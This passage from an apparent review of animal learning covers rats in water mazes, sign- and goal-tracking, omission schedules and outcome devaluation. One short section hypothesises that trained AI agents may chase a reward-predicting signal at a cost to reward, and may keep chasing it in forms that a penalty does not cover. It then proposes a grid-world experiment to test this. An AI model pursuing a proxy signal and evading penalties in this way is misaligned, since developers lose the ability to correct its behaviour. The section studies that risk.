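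Eight rats would rarely agree like this by chance, so the first probe alone is strong evidence. The other three probes used the same rats and mainly show that the preference lasted. The shifted rats also showed no preference for the old spot, spending no more time there than the unshifted rats spent at a location where they had never found a platform. They searched a little less persistently than the unshifted rats, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar position of the pool.

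The researchers call this behaviour directional responding, but the rats can't simply be swimming in one fixed direction, because a rat that always swam east would miss the platform from most starting points. The researchers first suggested that the rat uses the landmarks in the room to choose which way to set off, and the wall to judge how far out to search. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* offers another reading, in which the rat locates the platform relative to the pool's wall and uses the landmarks only to tell one side of the round pool from another.

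Another of the 2008 experiments supports that second reading. Hamilton and colleagues taught rats the task in one room, then took them to a new room and placed them on the platform for two minutes at a time, without letting them swim to it. They then shifted the pool for half the rats. Of the 16 in the shifted pool, 12 went first to the relative location. These rats had never swum to the platform in that room, so they couldn't have learned a direction to swim in, but they could have seen where in the pool they were sitting. The preference was weak, and five of the 16 mostly circled near the edge without crossing either location.

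### Filling the pool to the brim

If the wall matters this much, hiding most of it should change where the rats swim. Hamilton and colleagues filled the pool until 4 centimetres of wall showed above the water instead of 22, and fitted clear plastic sheets to stop the rats climbing out. Sixteen new rats had 12 training trials a day for two days, with a probe at the end of each day. This time, six of the eight shifted rats went first to the absolute location on both probes.

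Eight rats choosing at random would favour the absolute location at least that strongly about one time in seven, so the count alone is weak evidence. But the rats also reached the area around the absolute location sooner than the area around the relative one, and spent more time there. They didn't cross the exact absolute location significantly more often or stay significantly closer to it on average, and their overall preference was modest.

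A fuller pool also gives a swimming rat a better view of the room, which might explain the result without any special role for the wall. Hamilton and colleagues doubt this, because most of their landmarks hung high enough to be visible over the wall, and rats learned faster when the wall was showing. In another of their experiments, rats used the landmarks to find an exact place with the wall in full view. The experimenters kept the platform at one spot in the room and moved the pool among four positions during training. On the probe, six of eight rats went first to that spot. This group had learned more slowly than rats whose platform moved with the pool. When the pool moved between only two positions, rats did not learn the place.

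The preference in the brim-full pool did not last. In *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues trained separate groups of eight rats for 12, 24 or 36 trials before sliding the pool. Seven of the eight rats in the 12-trial group favoured the absolute location, though weakly. The 24-trial group split evenly, and all eight rats in the 36-trial group favoured the relative location.

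This resembles the shift that Packard and McGaugh saw in the plus-maze, but sliding the pool also rules out the possibility that the rats were following a constant compass direction, which the opposite-arm probe could not. So at least some rats begin with a true place strategy and give it up with practice. When the wall was clearly visible, though, the rats favoured the relative location as early as the eighth trial, and no shift appeared.

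People behave much the same way in a virtual pool. Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Control of rodent and human spatial navigation by room and apparatus cues*, tested 24 students, 18 of whom learned to take direct paths to a hidden platform. When the pool moved, seven of nine went straight to the relative location and only one to the absolute location. When the researchers removed the pool's visible features, people mostly went to the absolute location instead. The students sat still, so they could not have used smells from the room or the feel of their own movement. Eye tracking showed that they looked mainly at the room early in each trial and mainly at the pool later. That order fits the idea that the room gives the direction and the wall gives the distance, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either reading.

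### Making the rest of the room useless

In an ordinary laboratory, the experimenter can't list every cue a rat might use. Besides the posters, the rat may be using the hum of a pump or a gap in the curtain. Turning the landmarks once after training tests whether these other cues matter, while turning the landmarks every day during training makes the other cues useless from the start.

Vadher, Duszkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Intact spatial learning in Fmr1–/y, Syngap1+/–, and Grin2b+/– rat models*, compared ordinary rats with rats carrying mutations linked to intellectual disability in people. They used a pool 2 metres across, surrounded by a black curtain on which they hung a lantern, a white board, a high-visibility jacket and a sombrero. Each morning they turned the landmarks and the platform together by a multiple of 90°, so the platform kept the same position relative to the landmarks.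 A rat that relied on the pump, which stayed in place, would search where the platform had been the day before.

In a pilot with an open pool, the rats swam in a ring at about the right distance from the wall, which brings a rat to the platform within one lap wherever the landmarks are. They found the platform faster over the days, as they would if they were learning its location, but on probe trials they showed only a modest preference for the correct quarter of the pool. Morris mentions reports that blind rats also do surprisingly well in the task, except on probe trials. Finding the platform faster is therefore poor evidence that a rat is using landmarks.

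Vadher and colleagues made it harder for rats to search in a ring. They used eight clear plastic wedges to divide the outer pool into eight alleys that opened onto a central area, so a rat searching in a ring would have to swim into and out of every alley. The probe was the first trial of every second day, before the rat had found the platform in its new position. By the fourth day, every group spent more time in the correct alley than the 12.5% expected by chance, and the rats with mutations did about as well on these probes as the others.

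The experimenters then removed three of the four landmarks. A rat that needed the whole arrangement should no longer have been able to find the correct alley. Ordinary rats still chose it with only the white board. With only the lantern, one group clearly chose the correct alley and another fell just short of significance. With only the sombrero, none of the six ordinary rats tested did better than chance. Within a group, some rats spent more than 80% of their time in the correct alley while others showed no preference. Vadher and colleagues take this to mean that different rats had learned to use different single landmarks.

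That reading is reasonable, but the tests allow others. The researchers acknowledge that not every group was tested with every landmark. The order of the tests may also have mattered. In both experiments where the same rats had several one-landmark tests, the ordinary rats did worst on the first test, and they had a day of normal training before each later one. They may have got used to landmarks disappearing.

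The alleys also made the problem easier, since a single landmark can give a rat the rough bearing it needs to pick one of eight alleys. In the 1990s, Fenton and colleagues found that rats in an open pool managed with any two of four landmarks but did worse with one familiar landmark and one new one. Vadher and colleagues doubt that the alleys explain the difference, because rats in radial mazes also choose among fixed arms but do worse with a single landmark. Their results don't show whether rats swim to a place or in a direction, because they rotated the landmarks and never shifted the pool.

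### Scent trails and self-motion

On dry land, an animal may also follow the smell of the food or a scent it left on earlier visits. To mask the smell of the food, Harland and colleagues mixed ground cereal into the sand in every cup. They also left the correct cup empty on half the trials of one session. The rats made about as many errors without the food (3.4 on average) as with it (3.7), so they weren't finding it by smell.

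An experimenter can test whether an animal is following a scent trail by turning the maze and leaving the reward where it was in the room. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth with 64 dead ends, one of which had a water spout. The quickest route needed six correct choices in a row, and the mice learned it after about ten drinks. A mouse might have done this by following its own urine trail. Because the labyrinth was symmetrical, the researchers could turn it by 180° without changing its shape, so that any trail would now lead to the dead end opposite the spout.

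Three of the four mice tested went to the real spout without first visiting the false location. The fourth checked the false location once and then went to the spout. But for an hour or more after the maze was turned, the mice visited the false location 1.8 times as often as before and collected water at only 0.7 times the earlier rate. So they had noticed cues attached to the maze but didn't depend on them. The test doesn't show what they did depend on, because either a memorized series of turns or a memory of the spout's location would still have led them to the water.

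Changing the starting point tests whether an animal relies on another cue, its sense of its own movement. An animal that always starts from the same door could learn to go 70 centimetres forward and 30 to the left without looking at the landmarks. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena. The arena had four entrances, a quarter-turn apart, and a different black shape on each quarter of the wall. Between trials they washed and turned the floor so that the mice could not use scent trails or scratches to find the food.

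After 18 trials from one entrance, the experimenters moved the mouse's home cage, which served as its doorway, to another entrance. The mice then searched the spot that lay in the same relation to the new entrance as the food had to the old one, whether the cage had moved by 90° or 180°. Mice that used the shapes on the wall should still have found the right hole. Other mice learned just as well with no shapes on the wall, and mice could also learn in complete darkness.

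When the entrance changed at random from trial to trial, leaving the shapes as the only cue to where the food was, the mice did not learn its location. They got faster at reaching the food, but apparently because they ran faster. As with the circling rats, the time taken to find the reward would have misled an observer who measured nothing else.

Rats in a pool reacted differently to the same kind of test. McGauran and colleagues trained one group from a single starting point and then released them from the opposite side. The rats spent nearly half of the first ten seconds at the release point, then searched the correct area rather than the place their old movements would have taken them to. The difference may be due to the species or the water, but the landmarks probably matter too. The rats had lamps to go by, while the mice had flat shapes on a wall, and Morris advises using solid objects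 because flat ones work less well.

Although the mice relied on self-motion, they were not limited to one route. Xu and colleagues taught eight of them to find food at one hole, A, and later at another, B, always from the same entrance. When both holes were empty, five of the eight went to B and then on to A without first returning to the entrance. The researchers regard this as a shortcut of the kind that Tolman thought required a cognitive map. But three of the five had sometimes run directly from A to B during training, so only two were crossing between the holes for the first time. For another group, the experimenters moved the entrance by 180° before the final test. Those mice went to where B would have been relative to the new entrance, and then to where A would have been. If they had a map, it was based on the entrance they used rather than on the room.

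## Approaching the signal or the food

In the mazes and pools, an animal had to travel to its reward. Psychologists have also studied how animals behave when food arrives whatever they do. In a typical experiment, a lever slides into the chamber or a light comes on for several seconds, and food then drops into a cup nearby. Many animals go to the signal and bite or peck it, while others go to the cup while the signal is still on. Psychologists call the first behavior sign-tracking and the second goal-tracking.

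The researcher Zener noticed the difference in dogs in the 1930s, according to Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*. When a bell announced food, some dogs moved towards the bell and then backed away to eat. Others glanced at the bell and then stared at the food pan, and some looked back and forth between the two.

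Interest in the behaviour grew after 1968, when Brown and Jenkins tested whether pigeons would learn to peck a key (a small disc on the wall) without step-by-step training. Lewon and Domjan (2026) describe the experiment in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. The key lit up shortly before grain arrived, and the grain came whether or not the bird pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between the 20th and the 40th. Pigeons did not reliably start pecking if the grain came before the light or at times unrelated to it.

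The animal's behavior depends on both the reward and the signal. Rats lick and gnaw a lever that predicts food, but they sniff and paw at one that predicts pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain. They approach a light that predicts food, but when a clicking sound predicts it, they explore the food cup instead.

The "goal" in goal-tracking is only the food site, so a rat that goes to the cup is not necessarily goal-directed in Dolan and Dayan's sense. Rats may approach either the cup or the lever out of habit. Going to the cup early doesn't make the food arrive, though it may let the rat eat a moment sooner.

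### Moving the food away from the signal

In an ordinary pigeon chamber, the key is close to the feeder, so an observer can't tell whether a bird standing near the lit key has approached the key or the food. The short distance also means that a bird can peck the key and be eating a moment later, so the food may reward the peck even though the experimenter never required one.

Hearst and Jenkins dealt with both problems in 1974 by using a long box with the key and the feeder far apart. Their pigeons still went to the lit key, although they could not eat there. van Hest, van Haaren and colleagues (1986), in *Stimulus- and feeder-directed behavior in a long-box*, later used the same idea to find out when pigeons go to the signal and when they go to the food. Their key and feeder were 60 centimetres apart, at opposite ends of the box. The feeder stayed open for up to 15 seconds until the bird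 put its head in, and then for another 4 seconds. A bird that went to the key first therefore had to walk back and eat slightly later, but it lost no food if it reached the feeder within the 15 seconds.

Six of the 12 pigeons got food at fixed intervals of 20 or 40 seconds, so they could predict the next delivery from the time since the last one. The other six got food at irregular intervals that averaged 20 or 40 seconds. The researchers also varied how long the light stayed on before each delivery, from the whole interval to the last 15% of it.

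The pigeons on the fixed schedule spent more of the light's duration at the feeder end, and none of them pecked the key. The pigeons on the irregular schedule approached the key most when the light was brief, and five of the six then pecked it. For those birds, a brief light was the only good sign that food was about to arrive, while on the fixed schedule the light added little to what a bird could already predict. One weakness is that every pigeon had the long lights first and the brief ones last, so, as van Hest and colleagues acknowledge, the birds on the fixed schedule might have approached a brief light if they had not already got used to waiting at the feeder.

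With that reservation, the experiment suggests that whether an animal goes to the signal depends partly on how much the signal adds to what it can already predict, so an animal that goes to the signal in one set-up may well go to the food site in another.

### Cancelling the food

The long box prevents food from immediately following a peck, but food can still follow several seconds later. An omission schedule goes further by cancelling the food whenever the animal responds to the signal.

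Such a schedule separates two explanations that ordinary training confounds. A pigeon might peck because the light predicts food, which would make the peck a Pavlovian response, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. Or it might peck because food has followed its pecks, which would make the peck an operant response, maintained by its consequences. If food follows every light, it also follows every peck. On an omission schedule, a peck cancels the food for that trial. The bird should then stop if it pecks only because food has followed its pecks, but it may continue if it pecks because the light predicts food, as long as it holds back often enough for the light still to do so.

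Sheffield first used this method with salivating dogs. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled the food. Williams and Williams applied the method to pigeons in 1969. A key light came on for six seconds, and grain followed only if the bird had not pecked. Lewon and Domjan report that ten pigeons were on this omission schedule from the start. All ten started to peck, and nine kept pecking. The experimenters also switched some pigeons to the omission schedule after food had followed their pecks. These birds pecked slightly less often than before but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

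The pigeons lost food by behaving this way. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which models the experiment on a computer, only one pigeon in the first of Williams and Williams's experiments collected more than 90% of the available food. In the model, birds that can't resist pecking the key lose almost half of the 50 rewards in each session.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons keep pecking just because they are bad at connecting pecks with their consequences. Pecking on an omission schedule has two effects, either of which could reduce pecking. The bird loses food, and the light becomes a poorer predictor of food, since a bird that pecks on 60% of trials gets food after only 40% of the lights. To separate these effects, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds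 of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key made no difference, and the experimenters matched how often food followed the white key to how often it followed the red one. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it did not stop them from pecking.

*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) used one key colour to signal food and another to signal an electric shock, and pecking cancelled whichever was due. The pigeons pecked on food trials, which lost them the food, and did not peck on shock trials, when a peck would have prevented the shock. Their pecking followed what the colour signalled, even though the opposite behaviour would have served them better.

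Pigeons can learn to peck a signal, and persist, without food ever following a peck. The penalty still has some effect, so both kinds of learning can influence the same movement. Unlike a probe trial, an omission schedule gives the animal feedback every time. Experimenters use it to find out which behaviour survives that feedback, so they can't treat the animal at the end as though it had only had the original training.

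### An index for rats

Rats vary more than Brown and Jenkins's pigeons did. Researchers used to rank each batch of rats by lever presses, then call the top third sign-trackers and the bottom third goal-trackers. This method could mislabel rats when a batch was mostly one type. It also ignored cup entries, so a rat with 15 lever presses and 100 cup entries ranked the same as one with 15 presses and no entries.

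Meyer and colleagues replaced the thirds with the Pavlovian conditioned approach index, which they based on records of 1,878 rats. The lever stayed in the chamber for 8 seconds before each food delivery, and a computer recorded presses of the lever and entries into the food cup during that time. The index is the mean of three numbers, each of which runs from −1 (all cup) to +1 (all lever):

- **Response bias:** lever presses minus cup entries, divided by the sum of the two.
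- **Probability difference:** the share of trials with at least one lever press, minus the share with at least one cup entry.
- **Latency score:** the average time the rat takes to enter the cup, minus the average time it takes to press the lever, divided by the length of the signal.

Suppose a rat presses the lever 60 times and enters the cup 20 times in a session of 25 trials. Its response bias is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5. If it presses on 20 of the trials and enters the cup on 10, its probability difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it takes 7 seconds on average to enter the cup and 3 seconds to press the lever, its latency score is (7 − 3)/8 = 0.5. The mean of the three scores is about 0.47.

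Researchers usually call a rat a sign-tracker if its average score over the fourth and fifth days of training is +0.5 or more, and a goal-tracker if it is −0.5 or less. The rat in the example is therefore an "intermediate", although it pressed the lever three times as often as it entered the cup. Meyer and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at 370 rats trial by trial. Rats beyond the cutoffs made only one kind of response on more than half of their trials, while rats between them made both kinds on most trials. Meyer and colleagues call the cutoffs somewhat arbitrary and say other experiments may need stricter or looser ones.

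By these cutoffs, 35% of the 1,878 rats were sign-trackers, 30% were goal-trackers and 35% were intermediates. On the first day, most scores leaned towards the cup, probably because the rats had already learned to collect food there. Two separate clusters appeared only by the fourth and fifth days. By then, goal-trackers entered the cup far more often when the lever was present than when it was absent, so they had learned about the lever too. Another 51 rats got levers and food at unrelated times and learned neither response.

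### What the lever missed

The index depends on a lever that registers a press only when a rat pushes it hard enough. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, compared these automatic records with video. They trained 40 rats for 12 sessions with two levers, one followed by a food pellet and the other by nothing. Registering a press took 25 grams of force. An observer who did not know the rats' scores watched ten presentations of the food lever per session and classified what the rat was doing in each second. The categories included biting and grabbing the lever, touching it lightly, sniffing it, looking at it, going to the cup, and doing something unrelated such as grooming.

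Many rats had intermediate scores on the index, but on video most of them were occupied with the lever and paid little attention to the cup. One rat hardly ever pressed the lever and never entered the cup while the lever was out, so, judging by the automatic records, it seemed to have learned nothing. On video, it sniffed the lever, looked at it and touched it lightly. The share of a rat's behaviour directed at the lever had a correlation of only 0.40 with its rate of pressing, so one accounted for about 16% of the variation in the other.

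Townsend and Smith suggest calling a rat a sign-tracker if at least 75% of its scored behaviour is directed at the signal. However, they counted looking at the lever from anywhere in the chamber as sign-tracking, so some of the reclassified rats may have been watching the lever without approaching it. This can't explain the whole result, since many of the intermediates bit and grabbed the lever as vigorously as rats above the cutoff.

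The researchers then split the rats into two groups of 20 for five more sessions. One group was put on an omission schedule, in which pressing the lever cancelled the pellet. The other went through extinction, in which the lever appeared as before but no pellets came.

| | Omission | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Food after the lever | Only if the rat did not press | Never |
| Lever presses | Fell sharply | Fell about as much |
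| Cup entries while the lever was out | Rose moderately | No clear change |
| Behaviour on video | Mostly still directed at the lever, with more sniffing and looking and less biting and grabbing | Mostly unrelated to the lever or the cup |

From the lever presses alone, an experimenter would have concluded that both groups were losing interest in the lever. But video showed that most rats on the omission schedule still directed at least 80% of their behaviour towards it, using gentler actions that were less likely to cancel the food. The index was no better than the press counts, because it moved many of the omission rats into the intermediate range and still classed some of the extinction rats as sign-trackers when they were doing little or nothing at the lever. This is partly because a ratio can be high even when the counts are small. Among rats that never enter the cup, one that presses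 once in a whole session has the same response bias, +1, as one that presses 200 times.

The difference between the groups makes sense if rats approach the lever because it predicts food. The lever still predicted food under omission, and more reliably the less the rats pressed, but it predicted nothing under extinction. However, food may also have rewarded the persistent sniffing, because sniffing did not cancel the pellet and food often followed it. The schedule ruled out reward as the reason for continued pressing, but not for sniffing. An experimenter could check by using a camera to cancel the food whenever the rat comes within a few centimetres of the lever.

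### Why animals differ

Meyer and colleagues explain the difference by incentive value. They propose that sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food, but that the lever itself becomes attractive only to sign-trackers. If so, sign-trackers should be willing to work just to see it. Experimenters have tested this by letting rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear without food. Rats with higher index scores poked more, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 in two sets of data. This is good evidence because nose-poking was a new action in a different situation, so the result can't simply reflect a habit of pressing the lever.

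*Beyond dopamine* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. Both types of rat release dopamine there when the signal appears. In sign-trackers, but not in goal-trackers, the response to the signal grows during training while the response to the food shrinks. Blocking dopamine receptors impairs sign-tracking.

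Another account is that the two types learn by different methods. *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans* (Heck, Durieux and colleagues, 2024) explains that some researchers connect sign-tracking with model-free learning and goal-tracking with model-based learning. A model-free learner keeps a running score of how well things have turned out after a signal or an action, without representing what comes next. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of what leads to what, so it can go to the cup because it expects food there. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance* combines the two methods in one program and reproduces the behaviour of Williams and Williams's pigeons. The program needed one group of settings for most of the birds and another for the bird that collected nearly all its food, so the match shows that the account is possible but is weak evidence that it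 is true.

The dopamine results also fit this account. In a model-free learner, surprise at the reward gradually moves to the earliest signal that predicts it, much as the dopamine response does in sign-trackers. The two accounts are compatible, because the running score could be what makes the lever attractive.

When the food loses its value, a model-free learner's score for the signal should not change until the animal has had new experience with the signal, whereas a model-based learner should adjust at once. Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, found that letting rats eat their fill of sugar affected goal-tracking but not sign-tracking, as the model-free account predicts. Townsend and Smith, however, cite several recent experiments in which sign-tracking did fall after the food was made unpleasant, provided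 this was done in the training chamber. Sign-tracking may therefore depend on the food's current value more than the model-free account allows.

A third theory, called HeiDI, assumes a single type of learning, in which every rat forms links in both directions between the lever and the food. According to *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses*, rats differ in only two numbers, which represent how strongly they perceive the lever and the food. When the lever appears, it reminds the rat of the food. The rat goes mainly to the lever if its perception of the lever is more intense than its memory of the food, and mainly to the cup if the memory is more intense.

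The best evidence for this kind of theory also comes from Patitucci and colleagues. They trained 32 rats with two levers, one on each side of a food well. For half the rats, the left lever predicted food pellets and the right lever predicted sugar solution, and for the other half the reverse. With each lever, a rat's preference for approaching the lever or the food well was stable over time, but its preference with one lever did not predict its preference with the other. If some rats were sign-trackers by temperament, they should have tended to sign-track with both levers. In a second experiment, rats that found the sugar tastier, judging by how they licked it, did more goal-tracking and less sign-tracking, as HeiDI would predict.

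This is hard to reconcile with evidence from Meyer and colleagues that a rat's tendency to approach a food signal is a general trait. They report that the tendency is stable for at least 22 days, runs in selectively bred lines, and predicts how the rat will respond to signals for cocaine. If the tendency carries over from food to cocaine, it is odd that it did not carry over from pellets to sugar. However, Patitucci's first experiment had only 32 rats and found moderate statistical support for there being no relationship. Each rat's levers also differed in both position and food, so its preference might have depended on either. Training the same rats with two levers for one food, and then with two foods, would help separate these possibilities.

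Rats' preferences can change while the lever is still in the chamber, and *Prediction error in models of adaptive behavior* accounts for this by assuming that the lever seems less intense the longer it stays. With assumptions of this kind and two adjustable numbers per rat, HeiDI can fit many patterns. That flexibility is a reason for caution, but it also gives HeiDI an advantage over simpler theories. In *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior*, the effects of changes in training depended on whether the experimenters measured approach to the lever or to the food site, and on when they measured it. No theory in which behaviour simply increases with the amount learned can easily explain that, a problem HeiDI avoids.

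The evidence does not clearly favor any of the three accounts. The nose-poke tests are strong evidence that the lever becomes attractive in itself to some rats, at least with the food used in their training. Patitucci's results make it doubtful that a rat has one fixed tendency to treat all signals this way.

### A hypothesis about artificial agents

These experiments suggest two hypotheses about AI. An agent trained where a signal reliably comes before reward may learn to pursue the signal, even when doing so earns it less reward. If developers penalize one measured form of that behaviour, the agent may keep pursuing the signal in another way.

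The animal results don't automatically carry over to artificial agents. Pigeons peck at a food signal much as they peck at food, but an artificial agent has no such tendency unless its design or training provides one. Training that raises an agent's total reward should also discourage it from touching a signal when doing so cancels the reward, as long as the agent touches the signal less often on some attempts and so discovers that this brings more reward.

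A researcher could test both hypotheses in a simple grid world. During training, a light would come on next to the square where a reward was about to appear, so going to the light also meant going to the reward. The researcher would then move the light to the far end of the grid, as in the long box, and make the reward disappear after a few steps, so that a detour to the light could lose the reward. The test should include agents trained from several random seeds. The researcher could then train the agents that went to the light on an omission schedule, in which touching the light cancelled the reward, and train copies of them with no reward.

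The researcher would have to record each agent's position at every step as well as its contacts with the light. An agent that stopped touching the light but stayed on the square beside it might still be pursuing the light, or it might be staying because training gave it no reason to leave. To distinguish these, the researcher could subtract a little reward for every step the agent spent near the light and continue training. An agent that had stayed only because it had no reason to leave should soon move away, while one still pursuing the light should leave more slowly or find a way to stay close that the penalty did not cover.

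## Making the reward worthless

A cue-conflict test can show that a rat heads for the spot where it used to eat, but not whether it goes there for the food or out of habit. Psychologists separate the two by making the food worthless after training, a procedure called outcome devaluation. Most of the experiments use levers:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter puts the rat off the pellets. One way is to let it eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Another is to let it eat its fill of pellets just before the test. Control rats get similar treatment that leaves the pellets attractive, such as a full meal of ordinary food.
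3. The lever returns, but pressing it delivers nothing. The experimenter compares how often the two groups press.

The lever delivers no pellets in the third step because otherwise a rat that pressed out of habit would soon get one, dislike it and press less. It would then look like a rat that had held back because it knew what the lever produced. *Stimulus control of habits* found that rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed as much as the controls when the lever delivered none, but pressed less once it delivered them again.

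A rat that keeps pressing in the unrewarded test may still like the food, so a rewarded test afterwards is still useful. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats given amphetamine before training kept pressing in the unrewarded test even after the food had been paired with illness. They pressed less once pressing produced food again, so the pairing had made them want the food less.

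A rat may also dislike a reward without knowing it yet. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, for sugar water. After the sugar water was paired once with illness, the rats performed the second action less in an unrewarded test, but the first action did not drop. In another experiment, the first action also dropped if the rats had tasted the sugar water again before the test. So an animal can keep performing an action in the test because it hasn't yet learned that it no longer likes the reward.

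### How much practice makes a habit

Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave the first clear demonstration in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever's food and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. In a test without rewards, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had learned to avoid a food.

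*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) reports that these rats had earned 100 rewards. The first 50 took one press each, and the rest took nine on average. In an earlier experiment, Adams had trained rats for five days and found that devaluation did not affect their pressing. He suspected that the amount of training mattered, and in 1982 he compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, always at one press per reward. After devaluation, the 100-reward rats pressed less than their controls, while the 500-reward rats pressed about as much as theirs. Both devalued groups pressed less in a later rewarded test, so the longer-trained rats had learned to dislike the food too.

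The 500-reward rats had both pressed more and eaten more of the food. Adams tried to separate the effects of pressing and eating in another experiment. One group earned 100 rewards and a second earned 500. A third earned about 100 but also received several hundred free rewards while the lever was withdrawn. Only the first group pressed less after devaluation, which suggests that exposure to the food matters as well as repeating the action. But the third group's training also took more sessions, and Adams had found that spreading the same training over ten days instead of two could make rats insensitive to devaluation.

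Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on how pressing earns food. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that rats stayed sensitive if pressing faster brought food faster, but became insensitive if food was available only after a certain time had passed. This difference remained even when the experimenters matched how often presses produced food or the time between rewards.

Some rats stay sensitive to a reward's loss of value however long they train. Colwill and Rescorla found this in 1985 with rats that had several actions and two rewards to learn about. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that such rats keep experiencing a connection between their actions and the rewards. Nelson's experiments fit this idea, since habits appeared once rats pressed at a steady rate, and well-practised rats became sensitive again when the size or schedule of the reward changed.

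Rats that press a lever out of habit still remember what it produces. Nelson describes an experiment in which Coutureau and Killcross temporarily silenced part of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, which made their pressing sensitive to devaluation again. Packard and McGaugh's lidocaine injections had similarly revealed a memory of place that no longer controlled behaviour.

### Devaluing the food in a plus-maze

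With long training, rats in the plus-maze often shift from going to a place to repeating a turn, so turning might be the habit and going to a place the goal-directed action. Kosaki and colleagues tested this by giving each of 24 rats two opposite-start probes on different days. For an hour before one probe, the rat could eat as much as it liked of the chocolate pellets it had worked for, and before the other it could eat its ordinary food instead.

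After eating ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old food site. After eating pellets, only six did, and the other 18 repeated their trained turn. Going to the site apparently depended on wanting the pellets, while repeating the turn did not.

Another possible explanation is that the rats remembered where the pellets had been and avoided that arm because they were sick of them, which would have led them to the same arm as rats repeating their turn. Kosaki and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same rats should then have strongly preferred the food site while they still wanted pellets, and they did not. In their second experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus mostly repeated the turn whether or not they had eaten pellets first.

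*Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task* used devaluation to show that rats may turn either to get the food or out of habit, depending on how much training they have had. Knowing which cue a rat follows is therefore not enough to tell why the rat follows it.

### Five failures with people

Habits have been harder to produce in humans in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) knew of only one experiment that had succeeded in doing so, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Its 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate their fill of one. Afterwards, those who had practised for three days responded more for the snack they no longer wanted than those who had practised for one day.

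De Wit and her colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra practice. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and tested them without giving any shocks. Students who had formed a habit should have kept pressing for the disconnected wrist, but extra practice did not make this more common. It also did not produce stronger habits in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

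The groups were larger than Tricomi's, so small samples probably don't explain the failures. But 33 trials is very little practice compared with what goes into an everyday habit. People may still form habits, even though the results show that this much training doesn't reliably produce ones that a devaluation test can detect.

A person who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or a poor grasp of which response earns which outcome. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour the second explanation for people with compulsive disorders. Apparent habits in healthy people may also have another explanation. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined an earlier devaluation test with other measures and found that participants knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have controlled their seemingly habitual choices.

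### Passing the test without planning

An animal that stops working for spoiled food must be using the food's current value, but it need not be working out step by step where its actions lead. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe a learner that stores a prediction, for each state, of how often it will visit every other state from there. This set of predictions is called a successor representation. To find the value of a state *s*, the learner multiplies each predicted number of visits, *M*(*s*, *s*′), by the reward in the state visited, *R*(*s*′), and adds up the results:

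*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

In the full theory, later visits count for less, but we can ignore this in a small example. Suppose a rat in a start box, A, can run into a corridor, B, which leads to a food cup, C. The food is worth 10 and the corridor is worth 0. The rat can also stay in the box, which is worth 2. During training, it learns to expect one visit to B and one to C whenever it leaves A. Leaving is therefore worth (1 × 0) + (1 × 10) = 10, so the rat runs.

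The experimenter can now change either the food or the route, without letting the rat start from A. In the first test, the experimenter puts the rat directly in C, where it finds that the food is worthless. In the second, the food is still good, but the experimenter puts the rat directly in B, where it finds the door to C closed. In both tests, the experimenter then returns the rat to A. The table shows what leaving A would be worth to three kinds of learner, including the model-based and model-free learners that some researchers connect with goal-tracking and sign-tracking.

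| Learner | What it stored in training | Worthless food | Closed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A leads to B, B leads to C, and C is worth 10 | 0, so it stays | 0, so it stays |
| Successor representation | Leaving A brings one visit to B and one to C, and C is worth 10 | 0, so it stays | 10, so it runs |
| Model-free | Leaving A is worth 10 | 10, so it runs | 10, so it runs |

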